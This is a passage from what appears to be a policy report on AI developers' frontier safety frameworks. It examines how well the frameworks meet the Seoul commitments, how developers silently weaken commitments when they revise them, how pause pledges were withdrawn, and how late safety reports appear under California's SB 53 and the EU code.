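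The final version was also worded more loosely than the draft. In the draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In the final version, it dropped the commitment to outside testing and wrote only that it "may" notify law enforcement.

### What the published documents contain

The Seoul promise calls for a published safety framework to include risk thresholds and a commitment to halt work. METR recorded which of the twelve frameworks contain each of nine common elements, including capability thresholds (descriptions of what a model must be able to do before stronger safeguards apply) and conditions for halting work. Combining its lists shows that far fewer than twelve contain both thresholds and halting conditions.

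| What the signatory had published by December 2025 | Signatories, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| A framework, or the substitutes from IBM and Samsung | 14 |
| A framework for severe risks | 12 |
| A framework with capability thresholds | 9 |
| A framework with capability thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment | 6 |

The six companies in the last row are Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose frameworks also contain all of METR's other elements. Amazon and xAI set conditions for halting deployment but not development, while Magic set them for halting development but not deployment. Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA had no capability thresholds in METR's sense, though a company could conceivably define an intolerable risk another way.

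Cohere is the most doubtful case among the twelve. Its framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Cohere deliberately left out nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating AI because it considered research on whether these could lead to real harm too immature. That position is coherent, but it means the framework addresses different dangers from those most signatories prepared for.

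Even a framework with all nine elements may commit a company to very little. Meta promises to stop development when it can't mitigate a critical risk, but it counts a model's risk as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" one of Meta's threat scenarios. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta's threshold might never apply. xAI's framework counts as having a condition for halting deployment, but xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

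### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues tried to measure these differences by scoring the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Each criterion has a weight within its dimension, and a framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on it. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). A score of 0 means that the company never mentions the subject, and 100 means that the scorers could ask for nothing more.

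One criterion is whether the company describes the most risk it is willing to accept. The company could give a number of deaths, a sum of economic damage or a scenario. Meta got 75 percent because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it must prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. Google DeepMind got 10 percent because it ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining any of those terms.

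The median total across the twelve companies was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI (33), G42 (24), Meta (21) and Google DeepMind (20). Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18, xAI and NVIDIA 16, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8.

| Dimension | Median | Best company | All best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
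| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

None of the twelve companies scored above 10 percent for having a process to discover kinds of risk that it had not already listed. None set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions). All twelve scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6 percent.

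These scores don't measure compliance with the Seoul commitments. The commitments don't include an executive risk officer or a board committee, so a company could meet them in full and still score poorly. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a company describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company could score well for clear thresholds that are far too high.

The scoring is unusually open, with a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 judgements. It is less independent than it could be. One researcher first scored each dimension and two others reviewed the scores, so, unlike the White House study, there are no separate sets of scores from which to calculate agreement. The criteria come from an earlier proposal that three of the six authors had helped to write. The paper also discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came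 third.

The scores are too imprecise for a one-point gap, such as Meta's lead over Google DeepMind, to be meaningful. Other assessments rank Google DeepMind above Meta, partly because they also credit published safety research and model cards, which Stelling and colleagues left out. The gap between the top two and everyone else is much harder to explain by differences in scorers' judgment.

### The 54 percent company

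The last column of the table describes a company that doesn't exist. For every criterion, Stelling and colleagues took the highest score that any of the twelve achieved, then combined those scores with the usual weights. If *w* is the weight of a criterion and *s* a company's score on it, an ordinary total is

*company's score = sum of (w × s)*

and the imaginary company's total, which they call the *peer ceiling*, is

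*peer ceiling = sum of (w × highest s among the twelve)*

A company at the median could triple its score, to 54 percent, by adopting the best provision that any company has published for each criterion. Anthropic would gain less, since 54 is about 1.6 times its own score. Combining frameworks raises the score because companies do well on different criteria. For example, if there were only two criteria of equal weight, and one company scored 80 and 0 while another scored 0 and 80, each would score 40 overall, but a company that copied the better half of each framework would score 80.

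A company could easily borrow many provisions from other developers' frameworks. G42 has a risk committee of named senior managers and promises an annual external audit. OpenAI describes an internal advisory group that reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities, and a board committee that can reverse management's decisions. NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. Anthropic sets how often it will test its models, based on both elapsed time and growth in computing power. These provisions don't obviously conflict, and most could be adopted without any new science.

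The figure probably overstates what is achievable, though. The highest of twelve imprecise scores tends to reflect generous scoring as well as a good framework. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in capabilities (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI). They point out that such companies may find it easy to publish ambitious promises because nobody expects them to be tested soon. For example, a company can easily promise to stop training at a dangerous threshold if its models are nowhere near it.

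### Is the yardstick fair to a young field?

The criteria draw on industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where engineers have spent decades learning from accidents. AI companies, by contrast, started writing their plans before any model had the capabilities the plans cover. They might reasonably say that nobody yet knows how to convert a test result into a probability of mass casualties, and that a precise number would be made up. Stelling and colleagues concede much of this, calling their benchmark aspirational and accepting that low scores may be natural for such a new field.

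The defence works better for risk analysis than for governance. Even the combined best practices score only 39 percent in risk analysis, which fits the idea that the methods don't exist yet. In governance they score 75 percent, against a median of 20 percent. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors, and an AI company can appoint them without waiting for research. Yet nine of the twelve companies scored zero for a management risk committee, eight for an executive risk officer and seven for internal audit.

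Some of those zeros may reflect what companies left out of their frameworks more than how they manage risk. Amazon scored zero for internal audit. A company of its size almost certainly employs auditors, but its framework didn't say they would look at AI risk. This problem is milder than the one with the White House scores, where a company could score zero despite perfect conduct, because here the document itself is what the company was supposed to produce.

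A better defence of loose wording is that companies need room to learn. A threshold that seemed sensible in 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong thing, and a company that had promised to follow it would have to apply a bad rule or break its promise. Stelling and colleagues take this argument seriously, and conclude that current frameworks look more suited to internal experimentation than to holding a company to account. But California's SB 53 makes the framework the standard for judging a company's conduct, and an enforcer can hold a company to almost nothing if its framework says only "we may consider pausing".

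### What changed when publication became law

Anthropic and OpenAI responded to the new laws by writing a second document. On 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic became the first major AI company to describe how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It calls the document its Frontier Compliance Framework. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy "remains our voluntary safety policy", according to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, and sets out what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy because it was the more comprehensive of the two.

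OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. Its Preparedness Framework was public throughout, so the gap alone doesn't show that OpenAI was in breach. The new document serves as OpenAI's framework under California law and as the public summary of its framework under the European code. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks, and the new document as applying the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

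The differences between the two documents suggest what the law added. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer Frontier Governance Framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, close to the figures in SB 53. The Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The newer framework adds nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation and a wider class of risks from losing control of a model.

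Some of the additions lack detail. OpenAI sets no danger levels for manipulation. It calls this category exploratory and thinks it can handle the risk better by monitoring use after release than by testing beforehand. Its levels for loss of control are also exploratory, except those for self-improvement. For weapons, it copied the upper two biological and chemical thresholds from the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. The law seems to have made OpenAI publicly address more dangers without making it more precise about those it had already covered.

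Keeping two documents also affects what a regulator can enforce, because SB 53's penalties apply to the legal framework and both companies have now said which document that is. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may well fall outside the penalties, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. A decent argument for this arrangement is that if every sentence of a voluntary policy could lead to a $1 million penalty, lawyers would remove the ambitious ones, and readers would learn less about what the company hopes to do. But a reader who finds a strong promise on a company's website now has to check which document it is in.

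The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It judged that these had "weak teeth", since some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who decides. The institute's reviewers also found that all of these companies except xAI had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

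All five had published something before California's law took effect, so these revisions are little evidence of whether a law can get a company that has published nothing to publish. NVIDIA, the only signatory to leave METR's list of holdouts, also published before SB 53 applied. xAI comes closest to being a company prompted by law. It replaced its draft in August 2025, the month the European duties began. It had signed the safety chapter of the European code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a Wikipedia article copied in Kris Yotam's wiki. The timing suggests that the European duties played a part, but this is a single case, and xAI had been working from a draft for months.

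Mistral has also signed the European code. If it provides a model above the European threshold, it must give the AI Office a framework, but it doesn't always have to publish even a summary. Mistral could therefore write the plan it promised in Seoul, submit it to the AI Office without publishing it, and remain on METR's list of companies without a plan.

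## Changing a published framework

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own safety framework, but it also lets the developer rewrite that framework. For example, a company that has promised to test its models every three months and finds this too burdensome could change "every three months" to "periodically" instead of skipping tests and breaking its promise. Someone who reads only the new version would see that the company follows its framework, but not that it weakened the commitment.

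### What a developer owes when it revises

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't define a material modification, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out, so the developer first decides whether a change counts. The clause also doesn't specify what the justification must contain, or require the developer to mark the differences or keep the old version online. The 30 days appear to run from the change, so a developer could release a model under the new terms before the public has seen them.

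The European code is stricter. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to attach a changelog to every update, material or not, describing "how and why" they changed the framework. They must give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update. They must also reassess the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think that it has become inadequate or that their staff aren't following it. Any update should keep the framework "at least state-of-the-art", which gives the AI Office some basis for objecting to a weaker version.

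Neither set of rules requires a company to list each commitment it changed and whether the commitment became stronger or weaker. In February 2026, for example, Microsoft changed how often it promised to discuss improvements to its framework, from every six months to at least every twelve. Microsoft's changelog entry reads "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". That arguably covers both how and why the commitment changed, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the discussions might now take place half as often. Twelve months is the longest that California and Europe let a developer go between reviews, so in this case a legal requirement seems to have lowered a voluntary standard.

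The AI Office receives both versions and could compare them, but the public often can't compare European documents because signatories only have to publish summaries, and only in some cases.

### Measuring what companies leave out

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how much readers can learn from explanations like Microsoft's. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 public framework files from the same twelve developers METR had counted, along with 9 companion documents and whatever each company published to explain its revisions.

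Seven of the twelve companies had published at least two labelled versions of their frameworks, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of these pairs commitment by commitment. Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every deletion and insertion, for five of the others. Zhu treated those five as fully disclosed and traced one of them separately as a check.

A *commitment* here is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". The twelve pairs contain 710 commitments, 536 of them in the earlier versions. Zhu looked for each of these 536 in the later version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Most of the other 174 are new commitments.

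A change is *material* if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly the company binds itself, what it will disclose, or what happens after a given result. Replacing "will" with "may" is therefore material, but renumbering a section is not. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is also material, because the company has committed to every item in such a list, but dropping one from a list of examples is not.

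Zhu then asked what someone would learn about each material change from the company's own explanation, without comparing the two texts. A change is *announced* if this reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is *partially announced* if the explanation identifies the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not the direction or substance of the change. It is *silent* if the explanation doesn't identify even the group. The *silent revision rate* has two forms, depending on how they treat partial announcements:

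*strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / material changes*

*lenient rate = silent / material changes*

Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy from version 3.0 to version 3.1 in April 2026. Across the two versions, Zhu found 61 commitments, of which 56 stayed the same, four became weaker and one was new. The redline marks all five material changes, so both rates are zero.

Without the redline, a reader would have only the two written summaries that Anthropic published alongside it. Those summaries announce three of the five changes. A fourth is partially announced, because the summaries mention a change to how Anthropic uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports, which are its regular public assessments of the danger from its models, but don't give the direction. The summaries omit the fifth change, which affects when a Risk Report must cover a model that Anthropic uses internally.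 The strict rate, which counts the partially announced change as unannounced, is therefore (1 + 1)/5 = 40 percent, and the lenient rate is 1/5 = 20 percent.

### Most changes go unlisted

Companies published some explanation for eight of the twelve traced revisions. Of the 392 material changes in those eight, they announced 140, partially announced 134 and left out 118. The omission rate is 64 percent if partial announcements count as omissions (the strict rate) and 30 percent if they don't (the lenient rate).

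| Revision | Form of explanation | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changes to existing commitments that weaken or remove them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | List | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 (April 2025) | List | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version (February 2026) | List | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
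| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | List | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | List | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 (July 2026) | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

xAI made the other four revisions and explained none of them. Zhu left them out of the rate because there was no explanation to compare with the text, so xAI has no score. Counting all 88 of xAI's material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71 percent and the lenient rate to 43 percent.

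Writing more doesn't seem to solve the problem. Anthropic published about 14,000 words to explain version 3.0 but announced only 28 of its 86 material changes. Companies that published lists had a strict rate of 61 percent, compared with 70 percent for those that wrote prose, but with eight revisions that gap could easily be chance. Rates tended to be lower where the company had listed more separate items.

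Most changes to existing commitments made them weaker. Across all twelve pairs, companies weakened, removed or relocated 230 of the 306 commitments that they materially changed, or 75 percent. This doesn't mean that three-quarters of their promises got weaker, because companies left many commitments alone. Of the 536 commitments in the earlier versions, 43 percent became weaker or left the framework, 43 percent stayed the same and 14 percent became stronger. (These shares follow from Zhu's counts but don't appear in the paper.)

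Zhu's coding rules also raise the 75 percent figure a little. If a company strengthened one part of a commitment and weakened another, Zhu coded the whole commitment as weakened. Without these mixed cases, the share is 70 percent. The calculation also excludes new commitments, and Meta alone added 57. A framework could therefore have a high share of weakened commitments and still commit the company to more overall. Counting commitments can't determine whether it does, because losing one promise to stop development could matter more than gaining ten to hold meetings.

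Under the strict measure, companies failed to announce 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings and 62 percent of new commitments. The gap doesn't by itself show concealment, because companies also left out many changes they had every reason to advertise. Under the lenient measure, they failed to announce 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings. So companies were about equally likely to mention the area in which they had changed something, but less likely to specify that they had loosened it. Zhu infers no intent from this, since the staff who write changelogs may simply prefer to write about what they have added.

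Before version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind held that a model crossed the danger threshold for speeding up AI research if it "can or has been used" to accelerate progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 requires that the model has actually been used this way, and it compares progress with unspecified "historical rates". Google DeepMind's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened". OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. The second version of its framework replaced this promise with a clause that leaves outside testing to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentions the change.

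Meta changed its framework in early 2025 without changing the version number. The original version 1.1 covered models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. Meta replaced the file with one that omitted "match or", so a model that only equalled the best was no longer covered. Zhu found nine such replacements, mostly to fix spelling or links, and Meta's was the only one with material changes. A reader who had downloaded the framework in February would have had no reason to check version 1.1 for changes.

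### How reliable the rate is

Zhu was the only human coder. Zhu wrote the rules and settled disputed cases, while Anthropic's Claude models did most of the first coding and all of the repeat coding used to check it. Different models agreed closely on which changes were material and on their direction. They agreed much less on whether a company had announced a change, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

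Most of those disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partially announced. An earlier difficulty in telling silent changes from partially announced ones had affected the lenient rate, which fell from 53 to 30 percent after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, although the documents hadn't changed. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent, so it deserves more confidence.

Both rates also depend on how finely the coder divides a framework into commitments. Suppose a company changes two commitments and announces one, so that 50 percent of the changes are unannounced. If another coder divides the unannounced commitment into three because it covers three kinds of test, the rate becomes 75 percent. To check how much this matters, Zhu treated all the changes in one section of a framework as a single change, and counted it as announced if the company had announced any part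 of it. This method favors the companies. It lowered the lenient rate to 20 percent and the strict rate to 49 percent, which means that companies failed to announce clearly what had changed in about half of the affected sections.

Eight explained revisions are also too few to support detailed comparisons, and Anthropic's two revisions account for 42 percent of the changes. The difference between weakenings and strengthenings appears in seven of the eight revisions, which is suggestive, but OpenAI strengthened only two commitments and several others only four. Zhu's statistical test for that difference treats every change as independent, but changes in the same revision share an author and an explanation, so the test overstates how certain the result is.

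Zhu found a strict rate of 60 percent in the three revisions made before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent in the five made after, so there is no sign that the law's duty to publish a justification made revisions clearer. This is a weak test of the law because one of the five later revisions was to Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, not to the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote for the law.

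Anthropic publishes a changelog for the legal document and promises to justify any material update within 30 days. But by the time Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from the website that hosted them. A reader can see that Anthropic revised its risk tiers in March 2026 "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments", but can't check whether the new tiers are higher or lower.

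Zhu proposes that the law should require developers to list each material change and its direction. A redline would meet this requirement automatically, but readers would have to separate the important edits from the trivial ones. Readers who have both versions can produce a redline with software, so they hardly need the company's help with a small revision. A complete rewrite is harder to follow because almost every line differs and a commitment may have moved to another section or document. Anthropic's website lists redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its policy, but not for version 3.0, the most extensive rewrite.

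### The withdrawn promises to pause

In the biggest change in version 3.0, Anthropic openly gave up its promise that, whatever its competitors were doing, it would stop developing more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough.

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels that required stronger safeguards for more capable models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic softened this commitment in version 2.0, in October 2024. If it couldn't immediately meet the next level's standard, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and its chief executive and another officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change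 in Anthropic's changelog.

Up to version 2.2, Anthropic kept a narrower promise to pause training if a new model matched one that needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place. Version 3.0 made that promise conditional on competitors' progress. It applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay development as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, but only while it believed it had a significant lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix for commitments related to competitors.

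In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the restructuring. The first was that it had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a danger threshold, but they hadn't. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that clear results would persuade governments and rivals to act, but its uncertainty weakened that case.

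Anthropic's second reason was that governments had acted slowly and come to favour competitiveness over safety. The third was that the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report which concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily comply with them, but decided this would undermine the policy's purpose.

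These reasons don't all support the same conclusion. Uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is a reason for caution, and Anthropic had previously applied stronger safeguards when it couldn't rule out the need for them. Slow government action and unattainable safeguards are better reasons for abandoning a unilateral pause, because together they mean the pause might have no clear end.

Other companies have tied their safeguards to what their rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection, and it listed this change in its changelog. Under version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind can consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose when it decides whether to deploy the model. In April 2026 Meta made a different change, replacing "Do not release"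 with "Deploy with mitigations" as its response to a high-risk model. Meta must still reduce the risk to a moderate level before releasing the model, so the change is smaller than the new wording suggests.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have retreated from their pledges to pause. The expert reviewers who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute called this "moving goalposts" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. As Axios noted, the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, which is a reason to be careful with their verdict on how much harm the changes did. The changes themselves are easier to verify because the old and new texts are public.

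### Learning from experience or emptying the promise

Companies that need room to learn can make firm promises and revise them later, instead of making vague ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should judge a revision on its merits, without a strong presumption that change is bad. The writer says they would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" policy at the start if every later change were going to count against it. If critics treat every revision as a betrayal, careful companies will promise only what they are certain to deliver, and their frameworks will be even vaguer than they are now.

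Anthropic can also point to evidence that its policy worked while the commitments were firm. It developed better filters for dangerous chemical and biological content to meet its own standard, activated the stronger safeguards in May 2025, and found that it could do this at reasonable cost. But the same evidence supports the case against loosening the commitments. A firm requirement led Anthropic to build safeguards it might otherwise have postponed, and Anthropic loosened the requirements for the next levels because they looked much harder to meet.

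A company that has the safeguards it needs has no reason to pause, so a promise to pause matters only when those safeguards are missing and keeping the promise means losing ground to rivals. Competition was already intense in 2023, so this risk was foreseeable when the promise was made. A company that withdraws the promise because it would now lose ground removes it in the very situation it was meant for. Anthropic could rightly reply that withdrawing such a promise is more honest than leaving it in place and breaking it later, but the public is still left with less protection than it had been told to expect.

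Making a pause conditional on being ahead also means that the closer the race, the less likely it is that anyone has to stop. Suppose that two companies have equally capable models, neither can make its model safe, and both have promised to delay only if they hold a significant lead. Neither has a lead, so both can continue without breaking a promise. Each company also judges for itself whether it is ahead, using information about its rivals that outsiders mostly can't see.

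Anthropic replaced the firmer commitments with promises to disclose more. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explain where its safeguards fall short of what it recommends for the industry, and submit some reports to outside reviewers. It will also publish safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and grade its own progress towards them. Version 3.0 probably requires more reporting than its predecessor did, but it is less restrictive about what Anthropic can build. A company could report in full that its safeguards were inadequate and still continue development.

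The European code still contains a version of the older promise. Signatories agree to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company might try to include its competitors' conduct as a criterion. But it would have to justify its criteria in the framework it sends to the AI Office, which can challenge them.

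## Publishing safety reports when a model is released

Outsiders depend on a model's system card to learn what happened when the developer tested it. The company first decides whether a release needs a card. If it does, staff write up the tests, leaving out details that could help an attacker, and the company publishes the card before, on or after the release date. California's SB 53 now sets rules for which releases need a report and when it is due, but it leaves developers a good deal of discretion over which releases count.

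### Measuring the delay

The delay is simple to define:

*reporting lag = date of the first safety report − date the public could first use the model*

A lag of zero means the report and the model came out on the same day, and a negative lag means the report came first. SB 53 requires a lag of zero or less for the models it covers.

| Model | Public could first use it | First safety report | Reporting lag |
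|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025, or about two weeks earlier under a code name | OpenAI declined to publish one | Cannot be calculated |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Card dated 20 August 2025 | 42 days, by the card's own date |
| xAI's Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Card dated 12 August 2026 | 0 days |

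The table covers five releases by three American companies. Critics had singled out the four from 2025 because their reports were late or missing, so a random sample would probably show shorter lags. TIME, for example, contrasted Deep Research with GPT-5 and other recent launches that had same-day reports. Only Grok 4.6 was released after SB 53 took effect. The table therefore can't show how often developers publish late or whether the law has made them more punctual.

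Even for these five, the dates involve some judgment. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced that the company's new research tool was available to Pro subscribers from 2 February. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) came out on 25 February, the same day that the tool became available on the $20-a-month Plus plan, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted. The lag is zero if measured from the Plus release, but 2 February is the better starting date because anyone willing to pay $200 a month for Pro could use the tool from then.

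The date when xAI published Grok 4's model card is unclear. The wiki systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)* gives the model's release date as 9 July, and eight days later Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found that there was still no system card. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked "Last updated: August 20, 2025", but TIME reported on 29 August that xAI had yet to release any safety report for the model. Either TIME missed the card or xAI posted it later than its date suggests. xAI also finalized its safety framework on 20 August, so for at least the first six weeks after release, users had only the draft framework to consult.

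A date on a company's website can also be wrong. OpenAI's site dates the system card for its o3 and o4-mini models to 1 March 2024, but researchers who compared the card with other companies' reports dated it to 16 April 2025, more than 13 months later.

Grok 4.6 seems to be the case in which the safety report came out on time. 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026) reports that xAI, also called SpaceXAI, released the model on 12 August, the date on xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). Five days later xAI issued a revised card that corrected the results of four evaluations, including HackerBench and one on self-harm. The changelog names all four, which is more detail than many framework revisions give, but early users had been relying on wrong figures. Punctuality can conflict with accuracy, but publishing on time and then openly correcting mistakes seems better than waiting for a perfect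 card. For Google Cloud customers, the card came out before the model, since Google Cloud's *Grok 4.6* page gives a release date of 21 August.

The mean lag is about 22 days for the four releases other than GPT-4.1, which has no report. But leaving GPT-4.1 out of the average rewards a company for never publishing. It would be fairer to treat a missing report as a lag that keeps growing until a report appears.

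### "Experimental" releases

Google announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat its rivals on standard tests by "meaningful margins". On 2 April 2025, eight days after the release, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model beforehand and that more safety information was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch, in remarks TIME later recounted, that the release was "experimental". She said Google wanted to give limited access, collect feedback and improve the model, and would publish a model card when the production version was ready.

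That policy is sensible for a small trial, because the model may change before its full release, and a card about a version that few people used and Google soon replaced wouldn't help many readers. But this reasoning no longer applied by the time Doshi gave her explanation. Days earlier, Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, writing that it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap".

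Google then published its safety information in stages. The card of 16 April, 22 days after release, had only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April, 34 days after release, Google added a 17-page document with specific evaluations, in which it concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking. A longer report followed on 27 June, 94 days after release. The length of the delay therefore depends on how much detail a document needs to count as a safety report.

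On 29 August the activist group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. They asked Google to define deployment as when the public can use a model, to publish reports on a set timeline, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their tests. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) and TIME both quoted Google's reply that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. Google said its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo "rigorous safety checks", some of them by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers. It also told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 only after its release.

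The reply is about testing, but the lawmakers' main complaint was about publication. It is less clear than either side suggested whether Google broke its promises. In the White House commitments, Google had promised to publish reports for major releases more powerful than the best existing models, and Nolan and Kahn thought this almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Seoul, it had promised to be publicly transparent about how it was carrying out its safety work. None of the passages Nolan and Kahn quote sets a deadline for publishing a model's report. Google could say that it eventually published everything it had promised. The lawmakers could answer that people need a safety report when they start using a model, so the promise implies publishing it by then. The lawmakers' reading is more natural, but Google's is possible because the companies never agreed on a deadline.

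A late report may also be a sign of a more serious problem, that the developer released the model before it finished testing. Google said it had finished its tests before 25 March, in which case only the write-up was late. If it hadn't, it released the model without knowing the results. Outsiders can't tell which happened unless the report gives the dates of the tests. OpenAI's card for Deep Research does state that testing came before the launch to Pro users, though readers have to take OpenAI's word for it.

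### What California counts as deployment

SB 53 adds the missing deadline by requiring the report by the time of deployment. The act's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), doesn't mention experimental or preview releases, so the label by itself doesn't exempt a release. A release to outsiders is exempt only if its "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate the model.

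That exception covers a company that lends an unreleased model to a group of outside testers. It might also cover a code-named preview. Willison reported that for about two weeks before GPT-4.1 came out, people could use it under the name Quasar on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. OpenAI could plausibly have described that preview as an evaluation, although members of the public were using the model. Google would find it much harder to describe its release to hundreds of millions of people this way, even if it learned from their feedback. A court would have to decide what the company's primary purpose was, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

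SB 53 was not yet in force in 2025, so none of the 2025 releases could have violated it. If the act had applied to Deep Research and the model had crossed the computing threshold, the report would have been due on 2 February, because Pro subscribers are third parties. In harder cases, companies still have to decide themselves what counts as deployment. A checklist for corporate lawyers on Mondaq, first published in January 2026, advises them to identify every use that "may constitute 'deployment'".

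### Models that a company says are not frontier

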